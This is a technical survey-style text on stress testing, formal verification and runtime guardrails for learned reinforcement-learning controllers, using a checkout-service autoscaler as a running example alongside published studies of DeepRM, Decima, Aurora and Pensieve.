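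Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a different plausibility check, counting a failure only if a second, independently trained policy passes the same test. This discards any fault the two policies share, but it keeps testers from blaming an autoscaler for a surge that would overload the service even with every permitted replica running.

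### Searching for failures

Stresses can be combined in far more ways than anyone can test. A search uses the results so far to decide what to try next, and may find in a few thousand runs what random sampling would need many more to reach. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a tool called STARLA that does this with a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates:

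1. It runs the policy from random starting points and keeps the runs, 1,500 of them in the main experiments.
2. It scores each run by its total reward, by its probability of failure according to a model trained on earlier runs, and by how narrowly the policy preferred its chosen actions to the next best.
3. It looks for two runs that pass through states the policy values almost identically, then joins the beginning of one to the end of the other.
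4. It slightly alters a state in some runs and lets the policy continue from there.
5. After up to ten rounds, it executes the most promising runs and discards any that the policy cannot reproduce.

For the checkout service, one run might end with twelve replicas and a long queue of retries, and another might begin a surge from twelve replicas at the same utilisation. Joining them produces a surge that arrives while retries are still queued, which happened in neither run. But if the policy's inputs don't include the queue, the two states can look identical when they are not, so the final execution is essential.

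The researchers tested STARLA on two small benchmark tasks. In Cart-Pole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and a failure means running off the track. In Mountain Car, it drives a weak car out of a valley, and a failure means leaving by the wrong side. STARLA and random testing executed equal numbers of runs:

| Task | Are the initial random runs counted? | Runs executed | Failures found by STARLA | Failures found at random |
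|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | No | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole | Yes | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | No | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car | Yes | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA's gains of 11% to 32% come from policies that failed often. About a third of the random Cart-Pole runs ended in failure, so the experiment does not show that STARLA finds rare faults. Some of the failures STARLA found also depend on a slightly wrong observation, because the researchers gave the policy the stored state in place of its real observation when it departed from a planned run. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing may do better where simulation is fast, since it can execute many more runs in the same time.

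Policies that rarely fail are a harder test of search methods. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured the average number of tests each method needed to find a first failure. MDPFuzz, an established search tool, relies mainly on low rewards to find promising tests. The paper's own method, PRT, starts with conditions that a person has marked as difficult and then spreads its tests as widely as possible.

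| Task | Failures in 100,000 random runs | Random testing | MDPFuzz | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

In this version of Cart Pole, every successful run earns 500 points, so the reward doesn't show which successes were close to failure, and MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random sampling. In Mountain Car, low-reward runs surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed the fewest tests, although PRT found its first failure sooner because it spends less time on calculation. An autoscaler's reward may look normal until delayed requests trigger retries that make the queue longer, so a search guided by reward could easily miss that failure. An engineer can instead start at the extremes of the requirements, with too few replicas,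 the oldest readings and the fastest permitted growth in demand.

Kang and colleagues gave five search tools and random testing 12 hours each. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks because it spent no time on calculation. In a detailed driving simulator, where it ran only about 2,400 tests, it found 157 failures and MDPFuzz found 291. But the number of failures is a poor measure of a test's value, because MDPFuzz's driving failures fell into two groups of similar behaviour, while the random ones fell into about six. The tools rarely found failures from the same starting conditions, which is a good reason to use more than one. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) found that a version of the tool without its elaborate measure of coverage was more efficient, and that on some tasks the full version spent longer calculating coverage than testing.

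On the worst traces the network adversary found, the learned controllers Orca and Canopy lost less link utilisation than four hand-written controllers. Utilisation fell by 12 percentage points for Orca and 7 for Canopy, compared with 17 to 30 points for the hand-written controllers. The largest drop was for TCP LP, which is meant to give way to other traffic. The adversary's trace made capacity rise and fall in waves, and the queue left by each wave added to the next until the delay crossed LP's threshold. LP then cut its rate sharply and was still recovering when capacity returned.

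However, the adversary targeted only utilisation. On five of the six traces that Chen and colleagues selected, the two learned controllers had the longest queueing delays, so part of their advantage came from keeping more packets waiting. The search also did not reliably find the worst case, because four of the six controllers did worst on a trace designed for a different controller. Ruling out a failure therefore requires a proof, since a search can miss failures that exist.

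Operators can also use the traces they find to improve the controller. Chen and colleagues retrained Orca with adversarial traces making up a fifth of its training. This raised its utilisation on the adversarial trace from 85% to 92%, but its queueing delay on ordinary simulated traces also rose, from 14 to 21 milliseconds. A retrained policy therefore needs to go through the ordinary tests again, along with a new search for weaknesses.

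### Nine predictions about three controllers

In June 2026, Khilji and colleagues published stress tests of three influential learned controllers: the schedulers DeepRM and Decima, and the autoscaler Rossi. They expected production conditions to hurt the learned policies more than they hurt ordinary rules. Before running any stressed test, they wrote down nine predictions, one for each controller under each of three perturbations, along with the comparator, the size of the perturbation and the statistical test. A prediction succeeded if the comparator beat the learned policy under the perturbation.

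The first perturbation delayed the readings. In Rossi's case the delay was ten seconds, a figure taken from Google's telemetry. The second made the workload heavier-tailed. Both of these applied equally to the two controllers. The third corrupted only the learned policy's observations, while the comparator received the true state.

Each test consisted of 30 pairs of runs in which both controllers faced the same workload, so differences between easy and hard workloads cancelled out. To calculate a p-value, the researchers randomly flipped the signs of the 30 differences 100,000 times and counted how often the resulting average was as large as the real one. Nine independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 37% chance of at least one false positive, so they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on.

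The first three rows of the table contain the nine predictions, and the last two contain follow-up tests against other comparators. Positive numbers mean the learned policy did better. The units differ by system: average slowdown for DeepRM, a weighted cost for Rossi and average job completion time for Decima.

| Learned policy and comparator | No perturbation | Late readings | Heavier tail | Corrupted observations |
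|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM against a packing rule | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi against a simple threshold rule | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima against static partitioning | 3.0% better | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |
| Rossi against a Kubernetes-equivalent rule | −31.6 | +23.0 | −52.4 | −36.8 |
| Decima against a dependency-aware rule | +140,000 | +1,800,000 | +410,000 | +150,000 |

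Seven of the nine predicted reversals did not occur. The other two, both for Rossi, count as confirmed, but the threshold rule was already ahead without perturbation, and its lead grew only slightly.

### Why the failed predictions do not show robustness

Rossi's large advantage with late readings came from its comparator, the undamped threshold rule, which swung between the minimum and maximum number of replicas. When Khilji and colleagues replaced that rule with a controller that follows the Kubernetes specification, including its safeguards against such swings, Rossi's advantage fell from 965 cost units to 23.

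They then varied the Kubernetes-equivalent controller's settings. With late readings, Rossi beat it in three of eight configurations, by at most 62 units, and lost in the other five. In the other three conditions, though, the simple threshold rule did about 54 units better than the Kubernetes-equivalent controller. Protection against swings worsens results when conditions are calm, so a comparator chosen for its results under ordinary conditions may be the one that fails under stress.

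The assessment of Rossi also depends on whether the controller keeps learning while it runs, as the published version does. Without any perturbation, a frozen copy had a cost of 609 units, compared with 204 for the learning version. With late readings, the frozen copy's cost was 234 units higher than the threshold rule's. An operator who freezes the policy so that the version in service matches the one an auditor examined would therefore get the frozen copy's worse performance.

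The method of delaying readings exaggerated DeepRM's lead over the packing rule. In 68.6% of the affected steps, the rule's delayed choice was no longer possible, so the test harness made it do nothing. When the researchers let the rule place the first job that fitted instead, DeepRM still won, but its lead shrank by 63%.

Decima's published 21% improvement cannot be checked with its released code. That figure came from a comparison with tuned rules on a cluster of 25 machines, but the code provides only a simulator and omits Graphene, one of the strongest rules in the original comparison. Khilji and colleagues trained Decima with the released code for the full 10,000 rounds and measured a 3.0% advantage over static partitioning, the strongest comparator available in the code. Their result does not refute the 21%, because both the comparator and the environment were different.

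Other results suggest that Decima is better than the 3.0% implies. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018), which introduced Decima, reports a ten-job example in which its completion times were 19% shorter than those of a fair scheduler, which divides machines evenly among jobs. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) describes a decision tree that beat the fair scheduler by 27% and Decima by 4%, which puts Decima about 24% ahead of the fair scheduler. The tree is a set of rules an engineer can read, and it did slightly better than Decima's neural network, so comparisons should include such rules.

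In all four conditions, Decima also beat the dependency-aware rule, which favours the job with the least remaining work and reassigns machines as jobs finish. This rule seems to have performed worse than static partitioning, the original comparator, under all three perturbations, although Khilji and colleagues call it the stronger comparator. With corrupted observations, Decima beat static partitioning by 2,001 units and the dependency-aware rule by 150,000, so the dependency-aware rule must have been much slower.

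The researchers repeated the tests with smaller and larger perturbations, and one result reversed. At a quarter of the main delay setting, static partitioning beat Decima in 24 of 30 pairs (corrected p = 0.003). Decima won at all other settings, often by a wide margin. The researchers found no rounding error that would explain the reversal, and they withdrew the claim that Decima's result holds at any delay. With the heavier tail, Decima won only 16 of 30 pairs, and its average lead came from a few very large differences.

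The corrupted observations changed DeepRM's preferred action in about 70% of the states examined and Rossi's action in 21% of steps, yet the overall scores barely changed. One explanation may be that many of the available actions are equally good. To test this, the researchers cut DeepRM's visible choices from ten to three, but the corruption did no more damage than before, and the cause remains unknown. An average score can stay the same while many of a controller's decisions change. If a requirement limits individual actions, for example by allowing at most two replicas to be removed per minute, the tester has to check the actions themselves.

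### What the simulators leave out

The study's main limitation is that its simulators model queues, job placement and arrivals but omit contention between services for shared hardware. They also omit tail latency (the latency of the slowest requests), very short bursts and irregular timing. Khilji and colleagues argue that comparing two policies on the same simulated workload remains valid whatever the simulator omits. This is true for the simulated service, but on real machines each controller's decisions affect the amount of contention, so including it could change which controller performs better.

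The study covers three systems, two of them from overlapping teams. The follow-up with a production-grade comparator covers only Rossi. The metrics are averages of cost or speed, so none of the nine tests shows whether a controller would have met a safety requirement.

### A protocol for the checkout autoscaler

Khilji and colleagues recommend production-grade comparators, perturbations fixed in advance and separate operational metrics. For the shop, the test could run as follows:

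1. *Choose the comparator.* The engineer uses the Kubernetes rule with the shop's live settings and tunes it as carefully as the learned policy. Both controllers must first reproduce their known performance without any stress. Rossi passed this check, with every published figure matching to within 0.4%.
2. *Fix the policy.* The version under test should be the version that will run. *ARGOS* (2026), a study of learned service control, separates training from evaluation with a frozen policy, and cites evidence that results can vary widely with the random seed used in training. The engineer should therefore train several copies and report all of them. If the autoscaler will keep learning in service, it should also learn during the test.
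3. *Set several magnitudes.* Readings could be 0, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 seconds old, and bursts could multiply demand by 1.5, 2, 3 and 5. The shop's own telemetry shows which of these values are realistic, but the report includes every one.
4. *Write down the predictions.* One might be that, with readings up to 20 seconds old, the learned autoscaler has no more slow requests than the Kubernetes rule. The engineer also states which results would stop the deployment, and dates the document before the first stressed run.
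5. *Run matched pairs.* Both controllers face the same demand at least 30 times at each magnitude, and the analysis corrects for the number of predictions.
6. *Report the metrics separately.* Slow requests, time above 90% utilisation, changes in the replica count and running cost each get their own figures, including the worst run as well as the average.

A learned autoscaler can do better than the Kubernetes rule in all of these comparisons and still be unsafe, if both break the two-minute utilisation limit and the rule breaks it for longer. The engineer therefore also checks each run against the written requirements. Because the simulator does not model contention, the engineer then repeats the most damaging tests on real machines that carry no customer traffic, with other services competing for the same processors.

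## Proving properties of the policy network

Neural-network verification can rule out failures that a stress test might miss, but it can prove only a limited kind of statement. The engineer gives the trained network to a program called a verifier, along with a range for each input and a condition on the output. The verifier either finds an input within the ranges that breaks the condition or proves that there is none. For the checkout autoscaler, a proof can cover every utilisation between 80% and 100%, whereas a million tests check only a million points in that interval.

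### A two-neuron autoscaler

Most policy networks in this field are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. It outputs the sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny autoscaler has two such units and reads the latest utilisation u and the previous utilisation v, both in percent:

a = max(0, u − 60)

b = max(0, v − u)

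score = a − 2b

The autoscaler adds a replica if the score is positive and removes one if it is negative. Unit a responds to utilisation above the 60% target, and unit b responds to falling utilisation. The engineer wants a proof that the autoscaler never removes a replica while the latest utilisation is at least 80%, for any previous reading from 60% to 100%.

The verifier looks for a counterexample, which here means a negative score within those ranges. Each unit is either on or off, and once that is settled, the score is an ordinary linear formula:

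- Since u is at least 80, a is always on and equals u − 60.
- If v is no higher than u, b is zero. The score is u − 60, which is at least 20, so there is no counterexample here.
- If v is higher than u, b equals v − u, and the score is 3u − 2v − 60. At u = 80 and v = 100 it is −20.

The property is false because the autoscaler removes a replica when utilisation drops from 100% to 80%. With v at 100, the score is positive when u is at least 87, so the engineer can prove the property for utilisations of 87% and above.

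One family of verifiers hands these cases to a mixed-integer solver, a general optimisation program that accepts yes-or-no variables. Since v − u lies between −40 and 20, four constraints describe b exactly, with q equal to 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

b ≥ 0, b ≥ v − u, b ≤ 20q, b ≤ v − u + 40(1 − q)

A network with 48 undecided units has up to 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 281 trillion, so verifiers try to avoid checking most of them. *Bound propagation* calculates a range for each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs. For u between 87 and 100, a is at least 27 and b is at most 13, so the score is at least 27 − 26 = 1. This proves the property without checking any individual combination. In larger networks, the ranges usually become too wide to prove the property because they combine extreme values that cannot occur together. The verifier then splits the problem into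 smaller parts and calculates ranges for each, a method called branch and bound.

The best current tools combine these two techniques. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

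Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition counted 1 incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, so a property proved by a tiny margin may fail on a real processor. An engineer can guard against both problems by running a second verifier and requiring a score of at least 1 instead of 0.

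### Sequences of decisions: whiRL 2.0

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) extended verification from single decisions to sequences of decisions with a tool called whiRL 2.0. The tool represents the controller and its surroundings as a set of states and the possible steps between them. A *safety* property requires that a bad state never occurs, such as the service dropping below two replicas. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the autoscaler adding a replica if utilisation stays above 90%.

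The tool alternates between two kinds of search, bounded model checking and k-induction. Bounded model checking looks for a violation within k steps of a starting state. It can disprove a safety property but cannot prove one, since the failure might come at step k + 1. K-induction starts from any state, including ones the system may never reach. For a liveness property, it looks for k steps in a row without the good event. If there is no such sequence, the good event must keep happening for as long as the system runs. If there is one, the tool increases k and tries again. Each extra step adds another copy of the network to the problem, so the computation required grows quickly.

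Amir and colleagues proved two properties of Aurora, the congestion controller, using a network with 48 hidden units and a history of ten intervals. The first is that if the link stays excellent, with no loss and latency near its minimum, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. The proof took a few seconds with k = 2, which means that at least one of any two consecutive decisions is an increase. The second is that if packets keep leaving at least twice as fast as they arrive, with latency still low, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. This proof used k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. Both proofs assume these network conditions and do not calculate how Aurora's new rate would change them.

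Amir and colleagues also use whiRL 2.0 to look for *invariants*. Strictly, an invariant is a boundary between two sets of states that no step can cross. If every starting state is on one side and every bad state on the other, the bad states are unreachable. For Aurora, the tool finds something weaker: limits on single decisions. Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate on an excellent link, so whiRL 2.0 repeatedly halves the range of possible decreases until it has a proven upper limit on their size.

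A similar search found that several copies of Aurora followed different rules despite earning about the same training reward. When packets were being lost, some copies failed to slow down only if the highest recent ratio of packets sent to packets received was at least twice the lowest. In other copies, the failure depended on the absolute level of that ratio.

The tool took about 20 minutes to prove that Pensieve, the video controller, eventually chooses a quality below the highest when conditions are poor. The proof assumes that every four-second chunk takes the same time to download, between 4 and 15 seconds. The researchers checked those times in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the property remains unproved for times in between.

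For the job scheduler DeepRM, the tool proved that the network always prefers starting the second job to waiting when the queue contains identical jobs, even if the cluster has no free resources. An earlier version, whiRL 1.0, had found individual cases of this behaviour.

### Comparing the policy with itself: diffRL

Much of the earlier work on these controllers checks *point properties*, which fix the state or allow only small changes around it. An engineer might require Pensieve not to pick the top bitrate when the buffer is almost empty and recent throughput was exactly 0.5 megabits per second. Each check covers one small neighbourhood, and somebody has to decide which neighbourhoods matter and what the right action is in each. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, avoid this with *symbolic properties*, which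 leave both the state and the action open. Their framework, diffRL, checks statements of the form:

for all states x in X and all allowed changes s: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, X is the set of states under study, s is a change to the readings with a lower and an upper limit for each one, f measures how the two actions differ, and d is the tolerance. Two choices of f and s give the properties that diffRL mainly studies:

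- *Robustness* means that small errors do not cause large changes in the action. Every reading may move by up to ε in either direction, and f(y, z) = |y − z|.
- *Monotonicity* means that the action moves in the expected direction. For an action that should rise with one reading, only that reading may change, by between 0 and ε, and f(y, z) = y − z. The property fails if the action falls by more than d.

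Zangooei and colleagues' general definition has the terms of the monotonicity difference in the opposite order, which would require the action to decrease. Their analysis of Aurora uses the order given here.

To check such a property, diffRL feeds x to one copy of the network and x + s to another. This is hard for verifiers because a network like Pensieve's has one output per bitrate and picks the highest, which isn't known in advance. The framework therefore splits the property into *sub-properties*, one for each forbidden pair of actions. For example, the verifier searches for an x and s that make 1440p the highest output in the first copy and 240p the highest in the second, even though throughput has gone up. The property is false if any of these searches has a solution and true if none does.

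Pensieve's six bitrates form 36 pairs. With a tolerance of three levels, diffRL generates six queries for monotonicity and twelve for robustness. These queries include changes of exactly three levels, which the formula allows, so the test is slightly stricter than the formula.

Aurora doesn't need this split, because its network outputs a single number, the mean of the distribution from which Aurora draws its rate change. Zangooei and colleagues count a violation when a small change in the readings moves that mean from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25, which makes a switch from speeding up to slowing down likely.

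### What diffRL found

Zangooei and colleagues used three verifiers (Marabou, the mixed-integer solver Gurobi, and α,β-CROWN), with a limit of ten minutes per query. Each answer was "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". Besides Pensieve and Aurora, they studied CMARS, which divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users.

CMARS produced the most alarming counterexamples. In a lightly loaded network, changing its readings by no more than a thousandth of their range raised one group's allocation from 3 of 30 units to 29. In a busier case, with queues about half full and recent service violations, a small change cut the allocation from 9 units to 1. With 15 allocation levels, the policy network with an extra layer broke the properties substantially more often than the shallower one.

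Early in training, the larger Pensieve network often lowered the bitrate when throughput rose. Later versions did so less often, but a few violations remained at the end, and some queries that had been safe became unsafe with further training. A proof therefore covers only one set of weights, and every update needs a new proof.

The larger Pensieve network has 103,174 parameters and the smaller one has 27,142. They earned nearly the same reward, but the smaller network produced about 45% fewer unknown results. An operator who wants proofs therefore has good reason to try the smallest network that performs well.

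The best verifier depended on the network. Two verifiers could handle the larger Pensieve network's design, and of the queries that at least one of them settled, about 60% were settled by only one. Gurobi settled every query for the shallow CMARS networks. On one of the deeper networks, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi, and on the other, only α,β-CROWN settled every query.

Many of the timeouts occurred when the analysis covered the full range of every input. Narrower ranges gave clearer answers. All three verifiers proved all three of Aurora's properties on 70% of each input's range, but Aurora has nine inputs here, so that region is only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the volume of the full input space. On the full ranges, Gurobi found a counterexample to every property, and the other two verifiers ran out of time.

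The volume of input space an analysis covers does not measure how likely those inputs are, and the part left out may be the most important. One of Pensieve's properties concerns caution when the video buffer is nearly empty, but "60% coverage" means the middle 60% of each input range, which excludes the lowest fifth of buffer levels.

Engineers can use a verifier's results to improve the policy. *Canopy* (2024) runs a verifier while training the congestion controller Orca and adds the verifier's feedback to the usual reward. Designers can choose which properties the verifier checks and can apply the method to other learned congestion controllers.

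### A monotonicity property for the autoscaler

Zangooei and colleagues expect their method to work for FIRM, a learned controller that allocates processors, memory and other resources to cloud services, but they did not test it. For the checkout autoscaler, a suitable property would be:

*For every utilisation reading from 20% to 100% and every replica count from 2 to 50, raising the latest utilisation reading by up to five percentage points, with all other inputs unchanged, never leads to a lower action.*

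If removing a replica counts as −1, keeping the number as 0 and adding one as +1, this means π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ 0. Three of the nine pairs of actions are forbidden, so the verifier has three queries to answer:

| Action at the lower reading | Remove at the higher reading | Keep at the higher reading | Add at the higher reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Keep | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
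| Add | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Only the latest reading may rise, because if an earlier reading rose instead, utilisation would appear to be falling, and a lower action could be sensible. Because the tolerance is zero, an action that never falls over any five-point rise cannot fall over a 40-point rise, which is eight five-point rises in a row. With a tolerance above zero, as in the Pensieve tests, several permitted drops could add up to a large one.

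A robustness property must allow some changes in action, because any autoscaler that sometimes adds replicas and sometimes doesn't will have a threshold near which a tiny input error can change what it does. The engineer can instead require that a one-point error never turns adding into removing, which forces the policy to leave a gap between the inputs where it adds replicas and those where it removes them.

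Neither property is enough to make a policy good. An autoscaler that always keeps ten replicas satisfies both. The two-neuron autoscaler is also monotonic, since raising u never lowers its score, yet it removes a replica at 80% utilisation. So the engineer also needs direct limits, such as a ban on removing replicas above 80% utilisation.

### When nobody knows the right action

Engineers may not know exactly how the autoscaler should respond to a sale larger than any before. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) propose training several networks for the same task and checking how far they agree on unfamiliar inputs. They hypothesize that good policies resemble each other, while bad ones go wrong in different ways.

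For each pair of networks, a verifier finds the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in the new input ranges. A network's score is the average of these differences across all its pairs. The procedure removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats until the remaining scores are similar.

Amir and colleagues tried this procedure on 16 copies of Aurora that all performed well under training conditions, where the initial sending rate was at most 1.5 times the link's capacity. Only seven still performed well when the initial rate could be up to eight times the capacity. The procedure removed all nine poor networks and four good ones, leaving three good networks. Replacing the verifier with 1,000 random inputs sometimes left a poor network in the group, because sampling can miss the input on which the networks disagree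 most. The Aurora experiments required 24,000 verifier queries, 12 of which had not finished after 12 hours.

Agreement is evidence of good behaviour but does not prove it. If all the shop's candidate autoscalers learned in a simulator without retries, they could agree on a wrong response to a retry storm. The method also assumes a single right way to handle the new conditions, so it can reject a good policy that works differently from the rest.

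### From the network to the running service

An autoscaler can be monotonic and robust for every possible input and still be unsafe in operation. An example is the threshold rule that swung between twelve and eighteen replicas when its readings were a minute old. The rule is monotonic because a higher reading never produces a lower action, and robust because its thresholds of 55% and 65% are too far apart for a one-point error to switch it from adding replicas to removing them.

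The two-neuron autoscaler can oscillate even with fresh readings. Suppose demand exactly fills five replicas, and new replicas start working at once:

1. Five replicas run at 100% utilisation. The score is positive, so the autoscaler adds a sixth.
2. Utilisation falls to 83%. The score is now 23 − 2 × 17 = −11, so the autoscaler removes the sixth replica.
3. Utilisation returns to 100%, and the cycle starts again.

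Finding this cycle requires the equation utilisation = demand / capacity, which the network does not contain. To prove a claim about the whole service, the engineer would also have to model how long replicas take to start, how old the readings are, how retries build up and what other autoscalers do.

Verifiers can handle small models of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of nine control tasks, each combining a controller, a physical system with two to six state variables, and a *safety certificate*, a function that defines a region of safe states. The verifier has to prove that no step leads out of that region. Another set of tasks concerns the stability of a small drone, but it models the drone's motion with a neural network trained to imitate it, so a proof applies to the network's version of the motion.

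The checkout service could easily have more variables, since it has a queue, a history of readings, waiting retries and a second autoscaler. Engineers know the equations for some of these variables only roughly. It is therefore much easier to guarantee a limit on removals with a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions, than to prove that the service will always recover from a spike.

### Using traces to choose and interpret proofs

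Wide input ranges cause timeouts, so the engineer needs to know which ranges matter, and a decision trace can help. If utilisation in the shop's trace runs from 22% to 97% and the replica count from 4 to 40, the engineer can start with those ranges and widen them as far as the verifier can handle without timing out. The proof does not cover inputs outside the final ranges.

Separate ranges also allow combinations that never occur, such as a reading that jumps from 25% to 95% and back within 30 seconds at constant capacity. Zangooei and colleagues point out that including these combinations does not weaken a proof, since the property then holds for more states than necessary. But the combinations can produce irrelevant counterexamples, which the engineer can exclude with an extra constraint, for example on the difference between consecutive readings. Each constraint becomes an assumption of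 the proof and needs its own justification.

Traces can also show whether a counterexample is realistic. The engineer searches for recorded states close to it, comparing all the readings jointly. For instance, the CMARS failure in a lightly loaded network would be a serious concern if an operator's records showed similar conditions every night.

If no similar state appears in the trace, the engineer should be more cautious about concluding anything. In the two-neuron autoscaler's cycle, utilisation falls from 100% to 83%. If the old autoscaler always kept at least ten replicas, the trace may contain nothing like this, because adding an eleventh at full utilisation lowers it only to 91%. But if the new policy lets the service shrink to five replicas overnight, the cycle could occur every night. Before dismissing a counterexample, the engineer should therefore replay the recorded demand with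 the new policy in a simulator and check whether the simulated service comes close to the counterexample's state.

Zangooei and colleagues suggest that traces could also help in choosing which properties to verify. A program would calculate how the policy's output responds to each input at many recorded states, and propose a monotonicity check for any input whose increase nearly always moves the output in the same direction. This would save work, but the program would identify what the policy usually does, which may not be what it should do. If a policy had learned to remove replicas whenever the error rate rose, the program would propose that rule as a property.

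## Monitoring, action limits and fallback in operation

The code that enforces the limit of two removals a minute is one part of a loop that runs every 15 seconds:

1. The policy reads the state of the service and proposes an action, such as removing three replicas.
2. A check compares the proposal with the written limits. It may also use readings from the service, such as how long utilisation has been above 90%.
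3. If the proposal passes, Kubernetes carries it out. Otherwise the check blocks it or replaces it with a permitted action.
4. If violations continue, or the policy no longer seems reliable, a fallback controller takes over. This is a simpler, trusted controller, such as the Kubernetes formula.
5. Control returns to the policy once a stated condition holds, such as ten quiet minutes or an engineer's approval.

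Aerospace engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system would work the same way with a neural network in place of the pilot, because it does not depend on how the main controller decides what to do.

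### Moving the burden of proof

If the check and the fallback keep the service safe whatever the policy proposes, the safety argument needs no proof about the network. Unlike such a proof, it also remains valid after retraining. But it depends entirely on the check, the switch, the fallback and the readings they use. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller. One good reason is that if the check constantly overrules the policy, the operator gets only the fallback's performance.

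The check has to act while the fallback can still recover. A car heading toward a wall at 100 miles an hour from two feet away still satisfies the limit of not hitting the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. At distance d from the wall, with maximum deceleration a, the highest safe speed is √(2ad), so the check must trigger braking before the car exceeds that speed.

The checkout service has the same problem. Its utilisation may stay above 90% for at most two minutes, provided that demand rises by no more than half in ten minutes. Suppose demand is ten requests a second and each replica can handle one request a second. The fallback is a simple rule that adds one replica every 15 seconds, and each new replica takes a minute to start. If demand jumps to fifteen requests a second just after a reading, the service needs seventeen replicas to get below 90%. If it has thirteen, the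 fallback must add four, and the fourth is ready after exactly two minutes. If it has twelve, the fallback must add a fifth, which is ready 15 seconds too late. The check must therefore block the removal of the thirteenth replica, even though utilisation with twelve would be only 83% before the jump.

A faster fallback gives the policy more freedom. At full utilisation with a 60% target, the Kubernetes formula would raise the number of replicas from twelve to twenty in one step. All twenty would be working after 75 seconds, so starting with twelve would be enough.

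Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, or they can have the monitor simulate the fallback at every step. Calculating them in advance makes the check fast, but it becomes intractable for complex systems and may miss many recoverable states. Simulation is usually easier, but its forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go, and they leave out whatever the model leaves out, such as retries.

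### Guardrails inside an operating system

SIGOPS points out that a wrong decision deep inside an operating system is hard to detect, whereas people can often recognise a chatbot's wrong answer. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose guardrails for such decisions. Each guardrail consists of a property that the system checks while it runs and an action to take when the property fails. The table lists the paper's six properties and a possible equivalent of each for the autoscaler.

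| Property | Operating-system example | Autoscaler equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of each input match those in training | Demand and utilisation stay within the ranges covered in training |
| Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | Noisy measurements do not cause large changes in a sending rate | A one-point error does not turn adding into removing |
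| Outputs are legal | A program gets no more memory than is available | The replica count stays between its minimum and maximum |
| Decisions are good enough | A cache policy gets more hits than random choice would | Checkout has no more slow requests than under the Kubernetes formula |
| Decisions are worth their cost | The model saves more time than it takes to run | The policy saves more computing than it uses |
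| The system stays fair and responsive | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds | Other services on the same machines keep the capacity they need |

Decision quality is the hardest of these to check for an autoscaler. A program cannot measure how many checkout requests would have been slow under the Kubernetes formula, because the formula would have led to different replica counts. For a cache, a program can run the same requests through a simulated cache that makes random choices and count the hits.

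When a property fails, the guardrail can take four kinds of action:

- *Report* logs the violation and the inputs that led to it. This corrects nothing, so it suits early warnings.
- *Replace* swaps the learned policy for a known-safe one.
- *Retrain* starts training on newer data, away from the live system. Saxena and colleagues warn that a malicious program could trigger this repeatedly on purpose.
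- *Deprioritise* lowers the priority of other tasks or ends them to free resources. It is drastic, so they recommend it for cases where no fallback policy is feasible.

Developers write the rule, such as "latency is at most 20 milliseconds", separately from its trigger. A timer trigger checks the rule at fixed intervals, and a function trigger checks it whenever a chosen piece of code runs. Timers limit the overhead of checking, but bad decisions can take effect between checks. The limit on removing replicas therefore needs a function trigger that runs before each removal.

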